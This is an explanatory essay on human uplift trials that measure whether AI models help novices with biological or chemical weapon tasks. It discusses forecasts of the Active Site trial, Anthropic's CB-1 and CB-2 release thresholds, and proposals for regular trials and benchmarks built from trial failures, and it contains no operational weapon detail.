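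The forecasters didn't provide this breakdown, and a group's median answers may not reflect any one person's reasoning. Some may have treated a large uplift among novices as a sign that AI would also help experts. Nobody can check the estimates against outcomes, because an event they give a 0.3% chance will probably not happen in 2028 whether the estimate is right or ten times too high. The survey is a useful record of how informed people interpret a trial, but it doesn't measure the risk.

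### Why record predictions in advance?

After a null result, people on both sides can explain why it was bound to happen. Those who think AI is harmless can say everybody knew chatbots couldn't teach laboratory work, while those who think it is dangerous can say the result doesn't count because the participants wrote poor prompts.

The forecasts make both responses harder to defend. The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, so not everybody knew the result in advance. The forecasters also knew that the participants would be novices, so any who expected poor prompts to limit the benefit of AI should have predicted a small gain. A forecaster who raises that objection only after seeing the result has to explain why it didn't affect their forecast.

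Predictions also help show how much people learned from a trial. If all 77 forecasters had expected 7% and 5%, the same result would have given them little reason to change their minds. Righetti considers the trial informative partly because it surprised so many people.

Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance how each possible result would change their estimate of risk. This was one of Active Site's reasons for wanting the survey. Forecasters who say that a low success rate would halve their estimate can be reminded of that if the rate turns out to be low. Those who say that no result would change their estimate have shown that the trial doesn't address what worries them. The 30 people who left their estimates unchanged may have thought that most of the risk came from other sources.

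### Would experts become dangerous first?

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new capability before beginners do. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete the work, the same models may have been helping trained people for years. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a biodefence researcher.

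Companies have good reason not to rely on novice trials alone for warning of risk. If they wait for a significant result like the one Active Site was looking for, they could miss an earlier danger from people with partial training, who may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge.

But novice trials are evidence on a separate question, how many people could carry out an attack. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 100,000 of them trained biologists, and one person in a million in either group wants to cause mass death. The expected number of dangerous people is then about 100 among the novices and 0.1 among the biologists. If each dangerous biologist had a 10% chance of success and each dangerous novice a 0.01% chance, the two groups would pose about equal risk. If AI then doubled the biologists' chance and multiplied the novices' by ten, the novices would pose about five times as much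 risk.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If biologists were more likely than other people to want to do harm, or if novices' chances were so low that even a tenfold rise left them negligible, the experts would matter more. A safety programme therefore needs evidence about both groups.

No wet-lab trial of AI's benefit to experts appears to have been published. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run, partly because research on new designs needs closer oversight. A crossover trial would help with the large differences in skill between experts, but not with the need for oversight. Righetti also suggests that the novice trial provides some evidence about other threats, because models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. The link between scores is limited evidence for this, since people with different training may gain very different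 amounts from the same model.

### How Anthropic uses human trials in release decisions

Anthropic's release policy sets a separate threshold for each of the two questions. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

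Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes human trials as one input to a judgement of risk, alongside automated tests and specialist reviews. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final judgement. The human exercises were small and produced only written work. In one, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. In another, five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, planned a biological attack. Non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

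A third exercise gave six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an AI expert, 16 hours to solve a problem in plant disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in three pairs and a general microbiologist in the other three. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if both kinds of pair were equally good, generalist pairs would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No pairs worked without the model, so it is also unclear how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. For the same reason, the graders' estimate that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI is untested.

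Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block advanced biology, and limited Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, to vetted users. The company said it could not be confident either way about CB-1, so it treated that threshold as reached and applied the safeguards.

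Under this policy, a positive result from a novice trial would only confirm a decision Anthropic has already made. A null result could support loosening the safeguards, but only if the trial used a model at least as capable as the one being released. Active Site's null result came from mid-2025 models.

Anthropic ran no human trials for Claude Opus 5 in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that such trials are unlikely to change the assessment of a model that doesn't advance the frontier. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many of the automated biology tests. Anthropic still judged it less capable, partly because of a 24-hour protein-design project in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and the other none. That judgement may well be right, but three runs are not much evidence. The two models looked about equal on the short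 tests alone, which shows why short tests can't fully replace longer ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, also places the model between the thresholds, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, agrees with the conclusion but criticises the evidence. It says the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings. It recommends recruiting more experts and letting outsiders see the unpublished data. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same decision, partly because that model shared several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses.

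*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November results of the latest exercise, which used Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' opinions are the weakest of these measures.

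Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability, and asks what score would have counted as reaching CB-2. That is a fair criticism. Active Site named its primary outcome before the trial began, and a company could also publish in advance the feasibility score that would trigger stronger safeguards.

### How quickly do results go out of date?

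Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, and the newest model in the trial was six months old when Hong and colleagues published their paper.

A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one, so it needs an expiry date. If a 2025 model didn't help novices, a 2026 model still might. But if a 2025 model did help them, it would keep helping for as long as people could use it, and a better model would probably help at least as much. The internet-only arm's success rate should stay accurate for longer than the AI arm's, though not indefinitely.

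After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because there is evidence that 2026 models give better advice on assembling DNA. Parry and colleagues also note that AI has improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. The predictions would be hard to test with a repeat of the same size, because the difference between 7% and 11% of a group of 77 is about three people.

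### Should trials run twice a year?

AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't wait for a trial before every release. Righetti instead proposes running about two trials a year at first, and more later, to check the benchmarks that companies use for individual releases.

Suppose a trial tested three models that scored 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark, and only the third clearly helped novices. A company with a new model that scored 85 would have good reason to strengthen its safeguards at once, while a score of 50 would be less worrying. The next trial would check whether the pattern still held. With two trials a year and a few models in each, though, researchers would have few data points for relating benchmark scores to how much a model helps novices, and each point would be uncertain unless the trials were much larger than Active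 Site's.

The proposal depends on releases being reversible. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company that has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't take back the copies, so the evidence would have to come before the release. Righetti accepts that the proposal fails for releases like this, or when the possible harm between trials is too great or the wait too long.

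The first trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost $3.8 million at that price. A benchmark can be much cheaper, and METR estimates that one widely used set of virology questions cost $0.4 million. But models now often beat the experts on a new benchmark within months, so developers would have to keep paying for new ones. Staffing may be the harder problem. Four people spent a year or more on the first trial, though later trials should need less staff time because the first team had to invent much of the method.

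### Turning failures into benchmarks

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos similarly argue that laboratory trials are too slow to run for every model release. They add that a single trial can't serve as a lasting baseline, because even a change to a model's interface could alter how much it helps. They would instead use large trials to find the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, then recreate those moments as questions for new models, using text, pictures, sound and video.

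The non-existent red button would make a good test item. Researchers could show a model a video of the machine, ask how to start it, and check whether the answer mentions a control that isn't there. They could easily reuse the item with every new model, and unlike a question invented by an expert, it would be based on a problem that real beginners had.

Such a benchmark would be best at showing whether developers had fixed known mistakes. It could miss new ones, and it would not test how well novices notice a problem and decide whether to trust the model's answer. A model could also score well because its developers had trained it on similar questions. Righetti's trials could check for this, so the two proposals work well together. Researchers could build a benchmark from one trial's failures, then use the next trial to see whether more novices succeeded with models that scored better.

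### Preparing before the result arrives

Even a fast trial would come too late if a company started work on safeguards only after seeing the result, because filters for dangerous requests can take months to build. Righetti therefore suggests deciding beforehand which results would mean a company should start developing a safeguard, and which would mean the safeguard has to work reliably.

Early use also gives developers time to reduce false alarms, in which a filter blocks a legitimate scientific question. Most of a model's biology users are students and researchers, and their work suffers if a company installs a crude filter in a hurry.
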